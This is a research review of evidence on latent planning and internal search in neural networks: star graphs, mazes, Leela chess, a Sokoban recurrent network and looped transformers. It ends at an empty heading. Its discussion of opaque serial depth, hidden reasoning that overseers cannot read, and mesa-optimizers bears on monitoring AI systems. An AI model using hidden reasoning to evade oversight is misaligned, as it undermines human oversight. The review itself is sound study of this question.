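*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested latent planning on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections between nodes in random order, with random numbers as names. It also gives the start, which is the centre, and the goal, which is the end of one branch. The model has to answer with the first node on the branch that leads to the goal. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole branch, most simply by working back from the goal. The tests start with three-node branches because two-node branches are too easy, as the answer is then the goal's only neighbour.

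These precautions matter because networks readily learn shortcuts. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) examined models that had learned to answer graph problems directly. The models did well on familiar kinds of problem, but their accuracy depended heavily on how many connections led into each possible answer, which suggests that they relied on local clues like this one. In a star graph, the first places on all the branches have the same number of connections, so that number can't show which branch is correct.

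A model that has to write the whole route can take another shortcut. Each place after the first follows from the one before, so the model can get nearly everything right by guessing only the first place and then following connections. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that ordinary next-token training stayed at 50 per cent on star graphs, while training to predict several tokens at once succeeded. Xu and colleagues avoid this shortcut by asking only for the first place.

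Star graphs test look-ahead more than internal search, though, because search involves both following a long chain of steps and choosing between chains. Only one route leads back from the goal, so a model that starts there never has to compare alternatives.

### What training finds

Guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer branches, so Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score. With k branches,

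$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

A skill of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers. An accuracy of 70 per cent is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model "reaches" a given number of steps if it clearly beats guessing for at least one number of branches, even if it is still far from solving problems of that length.

Each model trained on branches of a single length and learned only from the final answer. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

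| Model | Weights | Training examples | Most steps learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 1.6 million | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 100 | 5 |

The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, so they switched off its written reasoning and tested it with prompts. It reached five steps from instructions alone and seven with three solved examples in the prompt. With the examples, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, and it failed at eight.

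Qwen 2.5-7B has about 4,400 times as many weights as the small transformer but learned no more steps. Qwen 3-8B learned as many steps as Qwen 2.5-32B, which has four times as many weights, so moving to the newer generation helped as much as increasing the size. The comparison with the small transformer is not entirely fair to the large models because they had far fewer training examples. GPT-4o might learn longer branches from more than 100 examples.

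Model size helped much more with the number of branches. The small transformer could not handle ten branches even at three steps, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly. GPT-4o also solved graphs with ten branches of three places (31 places in all) but failed on graphs with two branches of six (13 in all), so the obstacle was the length of the route rather than the size of the graph.

The training curves suggest why longer routes are so hard to learn. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gives the same accuracy as guessing. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorized the training graphs. A model that traces four steps out of five still gives the wrong answer, so partial progress gives gradient descent little signal for learning the full procedure. Making the small transformer wider did not help it learn four steps. Giving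 it 16 or 32 layers instead of eight did not help either, because it did not learn to use the extra serial depth.

These ceilings are approximate. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B learned graphs with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. Two branches should not be harder than five, so luck in individual training runs probably affected the results, and repeated runs might show higher ceilings.

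### Going beyond the training examples

Models could carry out longer plans than they could learn from direct training. Language models trained on five-step graphs beat guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, but models trained only on six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing. At six to eight steps, the main difficulty was therefore finding the procedure during training rather than carrying it out.

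Models are also limited in how far they can carry out a strategy they have learned. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-7B on graphs longer than those it had learned, 95 per cent of its wrong answers were places on the correct branch, as if it had stopped tracing too early. The small transformer's attention fits this explanation, because on graphs with several branches, its early layers attended to the goal and later layers attended to places closer and closer to the centre.

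Dense feedback can partly overcome this difficulty. All the language models easily learned 20-step graphs when they could write out the trace. Xu and colleagues then taught the small transformer to write its trace and gradually removed the written steps, starting from the goal. It learned to plan six steps latently on graphs with two branches, twice its previous limit, but it still failed at four steps on graphs with three or more branches.

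### Learning from easier problems

Small transformers can learn much longer look-ahead if their training includes easier problems. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used mazes of one-way connections in which routes can split and rejoin. The network had to output the next place on a route from the start to the goal. Random mazes rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, so the researchers built a training set in which every look-ahead from 1 to 20 steps was equally common and simple heuristics did not work.

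A six-layer network with a width of only 16 solved nearly all new problems at each of these lengths. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 also solved problems with look-aheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

Saparov and colleagues found that the trained networks had learned a search that can double its reach with each layer. For each place in the maze, the network keeps a set of places reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, which helps explain why the one trained on searches of up to 12 steps failed on slightly longer ones.

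This procedure is closer to internal search than tracing a star graph backwards is, because the network computes where many places lead, including places off the correct route. But it doesn't compare complete plans by how good their outcomes are, since a place either leads to the goal or doesn't.

The two studies appear to conflict because they tested different things. Saparov and colleagues showed that a small transformer can represent and carry out a long look-ahead, while Xu and colleagues asked whether training could discover one without easier problems to build on. A learner with a one in ten chance of finding each of five steps would find all five at once about once in 100,000 tries. If it got credit for each step it found, it would need only about 50 tries in total. A mixture of easy and hard problems helps gradient descent in a similar way, even though gradient descent does not guess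 at random. A network that has learned two steps needs to learn only one more to solve three-step problems.

The mixture of lengths may not explain the whole difference. Saparov and colleagues generated new examples throughout training, 883 million in all. Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer the same 100,000 examples 500 times, which makes memorizing easier. Saparov and colleagues also used networks in which every token could use information from later tokens. To isolate the effect of mixing lengths, a researcher could train identical networks on fresh examples, some on mixed lengths and others on a single length.

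A retest of the star-graph task also suggests that training is the main obstacle. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* They added a training signal for each intermediate place, so that the models learned to represent it in their activations. Qwen3-1.7B then solved 18 steps and Qwen3-4B solved 15, compared with 2 and 3 when the same models learned only from final answers. With fewer branches and longer training, models solved up to 31. (Ashuach and colleagues count one step fewer than Xu and colleagues for a branch of the same length.) The models did this without writing out steps when tested, so a low limit after ordinary training is weak evidence about how much hidden planning a model could learn.

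With about a nineteenth of the weights, Qwen3-1.7B therefore traced branches nearly four times as long as the longest that Qwen3-32B learned from final answers alone. This makes parameter count an unreliable predictor of latent planning, since training can make two models of the same size differ more in look-ahead than models of very different sizes.

Larger networks did not reliably learn to search more easily, either. When Saparov and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on mazes with up to 31 places, the larger ones made faster progress at first, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to solve the task. At a fixed network size, success became rarer as the mazes grew. All these networks were small, and the researchers say much larger ones might behave differently. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* reports that the results of ordinary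 training did improve with both model size and data on another maze, in which every place along the route branches in two.

### Planning in ordinary language

Most language models learn from general text, which was not designed to teach planning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether such training teaches models to take two reasoning steps at once. All the models answered direct questions about a person's year of birth almost perfectly, but most did little better than guessing when they had to find the year through an intermediate person without naming that person. Scale helped, but only the transformers from the study's largest training runs, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

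Size has a clearer effect on very short plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant", so a correct "an" suggests it has already chosen the noun. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size and passed 80 per cent at 14 billion parameters.

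They then tested whether the models' representations of the coming noun affected the choice between "a" and "an". Switching off the features for "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying such features in sentences that a model had got wrong often corrected them. Even the models with 4 and 8 billion weights had these features, but they used them less successfully. On a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

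These plans reach only a word or so ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models 985 opening lines of verse and asked for a second line that rhymed. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but they rarely shaped the middle of the line to lead up to the rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, did this in an earlier study. It chose "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it", then wrote a line about a starving rabbit. Choosing one word early and writing towards it is planning, but it is internal search only if the model also compares that word with alternatives by what each would lead it to write.

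A model can also contain information about a future word without using it. *Where's the Plan?* found such information at the line break in rhyming verse in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion. But when the researchers altered the activations, they found that these models depended on the last word of the first line instead. The models could have chosen a rhyme for that word when they needed it, without planning ahead.

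### Time horizons without written reasoning

Broader benchmarks may reveal progress that narrow tests such as mazes and rhymes miss. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and AI safety. Prompts and output restrictions kept the models from writing out their reasoning before answering.

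For each model, the team fitted a curve of its success rate against the time people need for each question. A model's time horizon is the time people need at the point where this curve passes 50 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95 per cent confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

The team also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, used to solve it. GPT-5.5 could solve half the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days.

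METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon doubled every 182 days on software tasks where models could reason in writing. At these rates, the horizon grows about 4-fold in two years without written reasoning and about 16-fold with it. The two trends were close until GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. But the benchmarks differ, so some of the gap may come from the choice of tasks.

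The estimate for unwritten reasoning also has weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times, with the help of examples of real ones. Using only measured times gives almost the same doubling time, 349 days, but the interval then runs from 166 to 1,883 days, or roughly six months to five years.

The main analysis also includes few long tasks. It uses mostly questions with short answers, and only one of its benchmarks, on spotting sabotage by AI agents, takes people more than half an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on that benchmark and on tasks of under a minute but poorly on five-minute tasks, which suggests that results on the benchmark are a poor guide to performance on long tasks in general. The team replied that including more long tasks barely changes the trend, and that leaving out any one benchmark doesn't change its conclusions. But many of the additional tasks involve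 writing code or acting over many turns, and a model can reason in its code comments.

Some questions test recall, which makes the horizon hard to interpret as a measure of planning. A person may need three minutes to work out an answer that a model has stored. Ward and colleagues reply that many of the questions require a lot of reasoning and their figure tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". But a model can answer a reasoning question with a learned heuristic, so a longer horizon doesn't show that it is searching.

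The headline trend tracks the horizon by release date, so it does not show whether extra weights, extra layers or better training lengthened it. Redwood Research found that the serial depth of open models has grown little in recent years. If closed models are similar, extra layers are unlikely to be the main cause. Better heuristics, or training that makes better use of existing layers, could explain much of the improvement.

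### How models use their layers

If language models solved harder problems by planning further ahead within one forward pass, they would use more of their layers on harder problems. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested this in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the later layers' computations changed.

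Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B considerably changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less and had almost no effect on later tokens, although the second half still mattered for predicting the next token. The second half therefore seems mainly to adjust the next token's probabilities rather than produce results for later computation to use. The model did not use more of its depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions that combined more facts.

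They also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one by training a linear formula to predict the activations of one from those of the other. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the shallow model resembled one halfway through the deep model. The deeper model therefore seems to spread similar work over more layers. If it had added new stages of reasoning at the end, its last layers should have had no close match in the shallow model.

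Among 132 models, deeper ones nevertheless scored better, even after Csordás and colleagues accounted for other differences in scale. Extra layers can therefore improve performance without lengthening any plan, perhaps by making more precise adjustments.

Training may determine how flexibly a model uses its depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on a relational reasoning task. When the training did not have to preserve their general language ability, the models used more layers overall to combine information and settled on plausible answers earlier for easier problems. When it did, the evidence for flexible use of depth was weaker. The models started combining information in earlier layers but did not reach plausible answers sooner on easier problems.

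*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) found a similar change as AI agents worked through research, coding and table-processing tasks. In the first turn, skipping a layer mostly had local effects. By the fourth, the effects extended across most of the network, and middle and deep layers mattered more for later tokens. The agents may have needed more depth to keep track of a growing task. But each turn also adds text, and one of the main measures is the largest effect at any position in the text, so that measure could rise simply because there are more positions.

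### Look-ahead in Leela

The most direct evidence of planning within one pass comes from the chess network Leela, whose 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Researchers ran Leela on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for a single square from the second run into the first. If this changed Leela's choice, that square's activations carried information that the choice depended on.

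The square where the player's second move from the current position would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 typically reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the next most influential square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent. An attention component in layer 12 carries information from the second move's square to the first move's square. A small classifier could predict the second move from Leela's activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent from those of an untrained copy of the network.

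*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended these tests to seven half-moves, meaning four moves by the player and three replies. The signal for the seventh was weak, which suggests it is near the network's limit. The study also tested alternative lines of play on 609 puzzles. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the other. This is the closest result so far to internal search, because it suggests Leela represents several candidate lines and that its choice depends on them. It is not conclusive, since separate heuristics for each line could produce the same switch.

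Unlike the language models that Csordás and colleagues studied, Leela seems to do much of its important computation in its late layers. Sandmann and colleagues had the network choose a move after each layer and measured how well it played. Its rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1,117 after layer 11, then to 2,268 over the last three layers. The sharp rise begins at layer 12, where the attention component carries information back from the future move. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because Leela's output stage was trained only on the final layer and may fail to decode what earlier layers have computed.

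The late layers also cause Leela's mistakes in puzzles where it finds the right move and then abandons it. To check whether training could have taught it to do this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally supplies its training targets. The search gave the correct move 93 per cent of the weight on average in these puzzles, so the training objective favoured the right answer.

Leela looks several moves ahead with 109 million weights, far fewer than the language models that struggled with four steps in a star graph. A half-move in chess is not equivalent to a step in a graph, but the comparison fits the other evidence that training for a task can matter more than size. The experiments that altered Leela's activations to test its look-ahead all used the same network, so they do not show whether a larger version would look further ahead.

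## Recurrent iterations

A recurrent iteration runs the same weights again, so it adds serial steps and arithmetic but no parameters. In an ordinary network, each added layer has its own weights, so parameter count rises with depth. A network with eight layers that runs its middle four layers four times has the serial depth of a 20-layer network (2 + 4 × 4 + 2) with 40 per cent of the weights.

Extra loops may be wasted, as extra layers were in the small transformers that Xu and colleagues trained on star graphs. So it matters what trained networks do with the extra loops.

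### Loops over depth, time and text

A looped transformer repeats a block of layers before it produces each token, which makes the forward pass longer. An agent that plays a game can instead carry its hidden state from one move to the next, so it can start a plan on the first move and finish it on the fifth. Some language models carry a hidden state from each token to the next in the same way. Voudouris and colleagues tested gated networks of this kind on artificial grammars.

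An ordinary transformer does none of these things. Each layer can use what the network computed for earlier tokens, but only in lower layers, so no hidden chain of computation can have more steps than the network has layers. The model can feed a finished result back into its first layer only by outputting it as a token.

All three kinds of loop add to opaque serial depth, because nobody can read the hidden state between iterations. Looping a block eight times multiplies that block's depth by eight. A hidden state carried from token to token adds depth with each one.

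### A small network that plays Sokoban

The clearest case of learned planning in a small recurrent network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced a network for such games called the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). "Model-free" means that the network learned only from rewards, without being given a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

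The best version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. That gives nine layer steps per move, and because the hidden state carries over from move to move, the tenth move can depend on a chain of 90 layer steps. The hidden state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each layer updates a square mainly from its immediate neighbours.

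In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released their own copy. Their levels have 10 × 10 squares and four boxes. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing. Of the network's 1,285,125 parameters, about 819,000 belong to the stage that turns the final hidden state into a move, and only about 446,000 belong to the three recurrent layers, where the planning takes place.

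After two billion training steps, this network solved 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, while a feed-forward network with 3.07 million parameters solved 59.4 per cent. One likely reason for the gap is that the feed-forward network, though it ran more layers on each move, carried nothing over from one move to the next. Guez and colleagues also compared the DRC on five Atari games with recurrent networks that had many more parameters but no board-like layout. The DRC did better on two games and about as well on the other three.

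### Time to think

An experimenter can give the DRC more time by repeatedly showing it the first position before it moves. Each repetition adds nine layer steps. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six repetitions raised the success rate on medium levels by "4.7%", while a 2025 paper from the same group gives that figure for ten. Neither paper specifies whether this means per cent or percentage points. From a starting rate of 76.6 per cent, the new rate would be 80.2 per cent in the first case and 81.3 per cent in the second. Beyond 16 repetitions, the success rate fell slightly.

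The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. When the network didn't get the six extra looks it needed to solve a level, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which suggests that it was acting on an unfinished plan.

The network also learned to make time for itself. Sometimes the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs points. Most of these detours start within the first five moves, when a mistake can do the most damage. Several experiments indicate that the network uses them to compute:

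- Six forced looks at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early detours.
- When the researchers replaced a detour with an equal number of extra looks, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.
- The network's plans were worse than usual when a detour began, and they improved about 60 per cent faster during detours than at other times.
- Networks trained with a cheaper "do nothing" action stood still instead of walking in many of these circles.

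Some of the detours were probably accidental, since the plan did not always improve during them. But overall, training seems to have taught the network to give up points for more serial steps of computation.

### How the network builds a plan

To read the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear formula that uses the activations for each square to predict which way a box will next leave it. The formula predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then edited the activations to point a box in a different direction, and the agent moved it that way in 49 per cent of cases. In many of the other cases, the new direction would have trapped the box. When they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the rate was 82.5 per cent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported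 a similar representation at about the same time. The two studies were not independent, because they shared an author and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted part of their method from the other study.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure that produces the plan. The three layers keep 96 numbers for each square in what they call channels, and 59 of these record paths. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds its paths in four ways, which overlap in time:

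1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
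4. If two paths leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks that the team trained separately.

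This procedure needs serial steps because a path grows by only a few squares on each run. In the 2024 study, a version of the network adapted to larger boards could follow zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide, but it failed on wider ones however many steps it was given. In the 2025 study, multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a level 40 squares wide. The network therefore seems to fail on large boards because long paths fade before they are complete, and neither extra loops nor extra parameters would necessarily fix this.

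### Does it search?

A plan is a sequence of future actions, while a search compares several plans by their predicted outcomes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found strong evidence of a plan but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had not found two plans in the activations at once, or any number that represented how good a plan was. How much extra time helped on a level was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

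The 2025 results weaken that conclusion. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. A route's strength also works as a rough evaluation, since targets strengthen it and obstacles weaken it. So for a single box, the network generates alternatives, evaluates them and selects one, which is a simple form of internal search.

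It is less clear whether the network compares complete solutions. The demonstration involved two routes for one box, but hard Sokoban levels often depend on the order in which the player moves several boxes. Nobody has shown the network holding two such orders and choosing between them. Its evaluation is also crude, because it does not add up the steps in each route. It picks a shorter route only because the two ends of that route usually meet first.

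Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimizer and say it settles whether such agents exist. Whether it qualifies depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented". The strength of a path represents whether it leads to a target, but the preference for short routes comes from the way the paths grow.

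The 2024 study also found a plan in the feed-forward network, so recurrence is not essential for having one. In DRC(1,1), which has one recurrent layer and runs it once per move, the plan was accurate only in the short term, but it also improved with extra looks. More layer steps per move seem to have extended the plan rather than created it, though the larger network also has about 300,000 more weights.

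### What a loop is worth in a language model

In language models, the usual way to value a loop is to ask how many new weights would lower the loss by as much. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 transformers that each ran 20 layers per token. Some used 20 separate layers, while others looped a block in the middle two, four or eight times. They extended the loss law to

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

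Here N_once is the number of weights that the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the looped block, and r is the number of loops. The exponent φ measures how much looping helps. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if φ were 1, and the repeats would add nothing if it were 0. The best fit was φ = 0.46 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.53).

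Take an ordinary model with 1 billion weights in 20 layers, or 50 million per layer. A looped model of the same width that runs four of its layers four times needs only eight layers:

- The four layers it uses once have 200 million weights.
- The four looped layers have another 200 million. A small component that feeds the input back into each loop brings the total to about 410 million.
- Four loops multiply the value of the looped layers by 4^0.46, or about 1.89. The model is therefore worth 200 + 1.89 × 200, or about 580 million weights.
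- It still runs 20 layers per token, so it costs as much to train as the model with 1 billion.

Looping therefore saves memory but wastes training compute, at least as measured by loss. A looped model with r = 4, trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest runs in the main experiment, still had a loss 0.061 higher than an ordinary model's, a gap similar to that for smaller models.

The exponent also depends on how engineers build and train the loop. Many save compute by skipping the backward pass for the early loops. This lowered the loss, because the saved compute allowed training on more text, but it also lowered φ to 0.38. Giving the model two parallel hidden states, which it mixes between loops, raised φ to 0.65. The value of 0.46 therefore applies to one design, and better designs may gain more from each loop.

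### Returns that level off

Under this formula, a model could gain without limit by looping more. Schwethelm and colleagues themselves regard it as an approximation for small numbers of loops. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, a September 2026 paper from Meta, fitted a formula with a ceiling:

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}-N}{N_{\text{loop}}}=\kappa_1\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{R-1}{\kappa_2}\right)\right]$$

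Here N_eff is the size of an unlooped model with the same loss, N_loop is the number of weights in the looped block and R is the number of loops. The left side is the gain from looping as a share of the block's weights. The constant κ₁ is the maximum gain, and κ₂ determines how quickly the gain approaches it. For ordinary transformers the fitted values are κ₁ = 0.37 and κ₂ = 1.40, so even endless looping would add the equivalent of only 37 per cent of the block's weights.

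The limit is higher in mixture-of-experts models, where the router can send a token to different experts on each loop. With eight times as many experts and eight loops, a token reached about 1.7 times as many different experts as in a single pass. The table gives each formula's value for a looped block as a multiple of its value for the same block run once. The last column assumes a model that uses one eighth of its weights for each token.

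| Loops | Schwethelm and colleagues, φ = 0.46 | Chen and colleagues, ordinary transformer | Chen and colleagues, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 3.58 | 1.37 | 1.73 |

The two studies already disagree at two loops, perhaps partly because Schwethelm and colleagues shrank the looped block as they added loops, while Chen and colleagues kept its size fixed. For larger numbers of loops, the formula with a ceiling has better support. Chen and colleagues fitted both kinds of formula to models with up to eight loops, then used the formulas to predict the loss of models with 16 loops. The typical error was 0.009 with the ceiling and 0.031 without it.

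A ceiling on this measure means that the later loops do little for the average token. Serial depth still increases with every loop, since 16 loops run the block 16 times. A few tokens that need a long chain of steps could benefit from the later loops without visibly changing the loss.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Tests of particular abilities support this distinction. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) found that looped models trail ordinary ones on knowledge but not on reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues note that two looped models with about 3 billion weights, Huginn (Geiping and colleagues, 2025) and Ouro (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), often match much larger ordinary models. But each loop requires more training compute, so these two results alone do not show that looping is a better use of compute.

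Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained a 28-layer model that runs its middle 12 layers eight times, for 112 layer steps in total, and compared it with two ordinary models. One has 28 layers and is the same size as the looped model. The other has 112 layers, which gives it the same serial depth as the looped model but four times the weights. They trained all three on the same amount of text. The last column gives the share of the gap between the two ordinary models that looping closed.

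| Test | 28 layers | 28 layers, looped | 112 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |

Looping recovered almost all the benefit of the extra layers on school mathematics but only a quarter of it on factual questions. We would expect this if storing facts requires weights and calculating requires steps. But performance does not depend only on the number of steps. A model that looped all 28 of its layers four times, as Ouro does, also ran 112 steps with the same number of weights, but it scored 55.0 on GSM8K and only 20.8 on MATH500.

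The pattern also holds in larger mixture-of-experts models. Huang and colleagues found that a looped model with 8 billion weights beat an unlooped one with four times as many weights on GSM8K and DROP, and matched it on MATH500. Chen and colleagues compared models at equal training compute. Their looped model with 1.3 billion weights roughly matched an unlooped one with 2.9 billion on two reasoning tests, but scored 27 per cent on TriviaQA, compared with 40 per cent for the larger model. The larger model was also trained on about twice as much text, so its better memory for facts was not due to its weights alone.

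The advantage in reasoning is less consistent than the disadvantage in knowledge. In the smaller models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained, the number of loops had no consistent effect on performance on arithmetic word problems or simple reasoning tasks. None of these tests measures internal search. School mathematics problems usually require several steps in the right order, and a model can carry these out without comparing alternatives.

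### Steps inside the loop

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) examines what each loop does by using a task whose intermediate steps all have known answers. The prompt lists the connections of a ring of 16 places in random order, then gives a starting place and a number of hops. The network must output the place where those hops end.

A four-layer block looped eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer network, with the same serial depth and eight times the weights, failed in all five. At a lower learning rate, the ordinary network succeeded in four runs out of five, so it could represent a solution but was harder to train. On a ring of 32 places, the looped network learned the first six hops in one run out of three, but the ordinary network never got past the first. All these networks were trained on single hops first and then on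 gradually longer routes, which may be why they did better than the small transformers trained only on star graphs of a fixed length.

The researchers could also read the intermediate places from the activations. In two of the three runs they examined, a two-layer block looped 16 times took about one hop per loop. It finished an eight-hop route by the twelfth loop and made no further hops in the remaining loops. An eight-layer block looped only four times fitted several hops into each loop. Training therefore adjusts the number of hops per loop to the number of loops available.

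To check that the network used these intermediate results, Sesodia and colleagues copied in activations from a run on the same ring that had started elsewhere. The network then completed the other route. In two of three runs, it always did so when they made the copy after the second loop or later. This is good evidence that loops carry out successive steps of a calculation, but not that they perform a search, because each place in the ring leads to only one other.

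Results from Huginn, a model trained on ordinary text, are less clear. Sesodia and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little sign of Huginn doing one reasoning step per loop. They suggest that the study's method may have missed some reasoning steps, but also that Huginn's training may not have produced them, since the number of loops varied from one training step to the next. They cite another study in which looped language models settled into repeating similar stages of processing on every loop, which looks more like refining an answer than searching further.

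### Adding loops after training

If a looped model had learned a general search procedure, running it for longer should let it solve harder problems than it was trained on. So far, language models have mostly not done this. Schwethelm and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prairie and colleagues in which the benefit of extra loops levelled off at about the average number used in training. They add that Ouro's developers reported no gains beyond its trained depth.

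Up to that point, the gains can be large. Chen and colleagues trained a model that can answer after different numbers of loops. Its score on GSM8K rose from 10.5 with one loop to 30.0 with two and 41.0 with three, then stayed at about 41 with four and five. But the gains are large partly because the model does so badly when stopped early. With one loop, it scores far below the 42.9 of the larger unlooped model.

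The Sokoban network is a partial exception. It solved more levels when researchers gave it extra looks that it had not had in training, but the gain was modest and did not continue beyond 16 looks.

Extra loops therefore seem to extend a calculation only as far as the network's training allows. A better test of search would use mazes with many dead ends. Researchers could count how many routes the activations represent after each loop and check whether further loops add routes or only strengthen the one already chosen.

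### Small puzzle solvers

In 2025, some very small recurrent networks attracted attention by solving puzzles that were difficult for large language models. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by Guan Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters and two hidden states, one that changes quickly and one slowly. It learned to solve difficult Sudoku and maze puzzles from about a thousand examples of each, and did well for its size on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require finding an unfamiliar rule.

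Later work gave reasons to doubt the explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, found that replacing the two-level design with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered performance only slightly. Much of the benefit came from an outer loop that fed the network's answer back to it for revision. The Tiny Recursive Model, published later that year, had no hierarchy and scored higher on the same puzzles with 7 million parameters. Huang and colleagues tried separate fast and slow states in looped language models and found mixed or negative effects.

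These networks are strong evidence that repeated computation can make up for a small parameter count on a narrow task. It is unclear whether they search internally. A network can solve a Sudoku by revising one answer many times, but this is internal search only if the network also keeps alternative answers and compares them.

### Looping in current models

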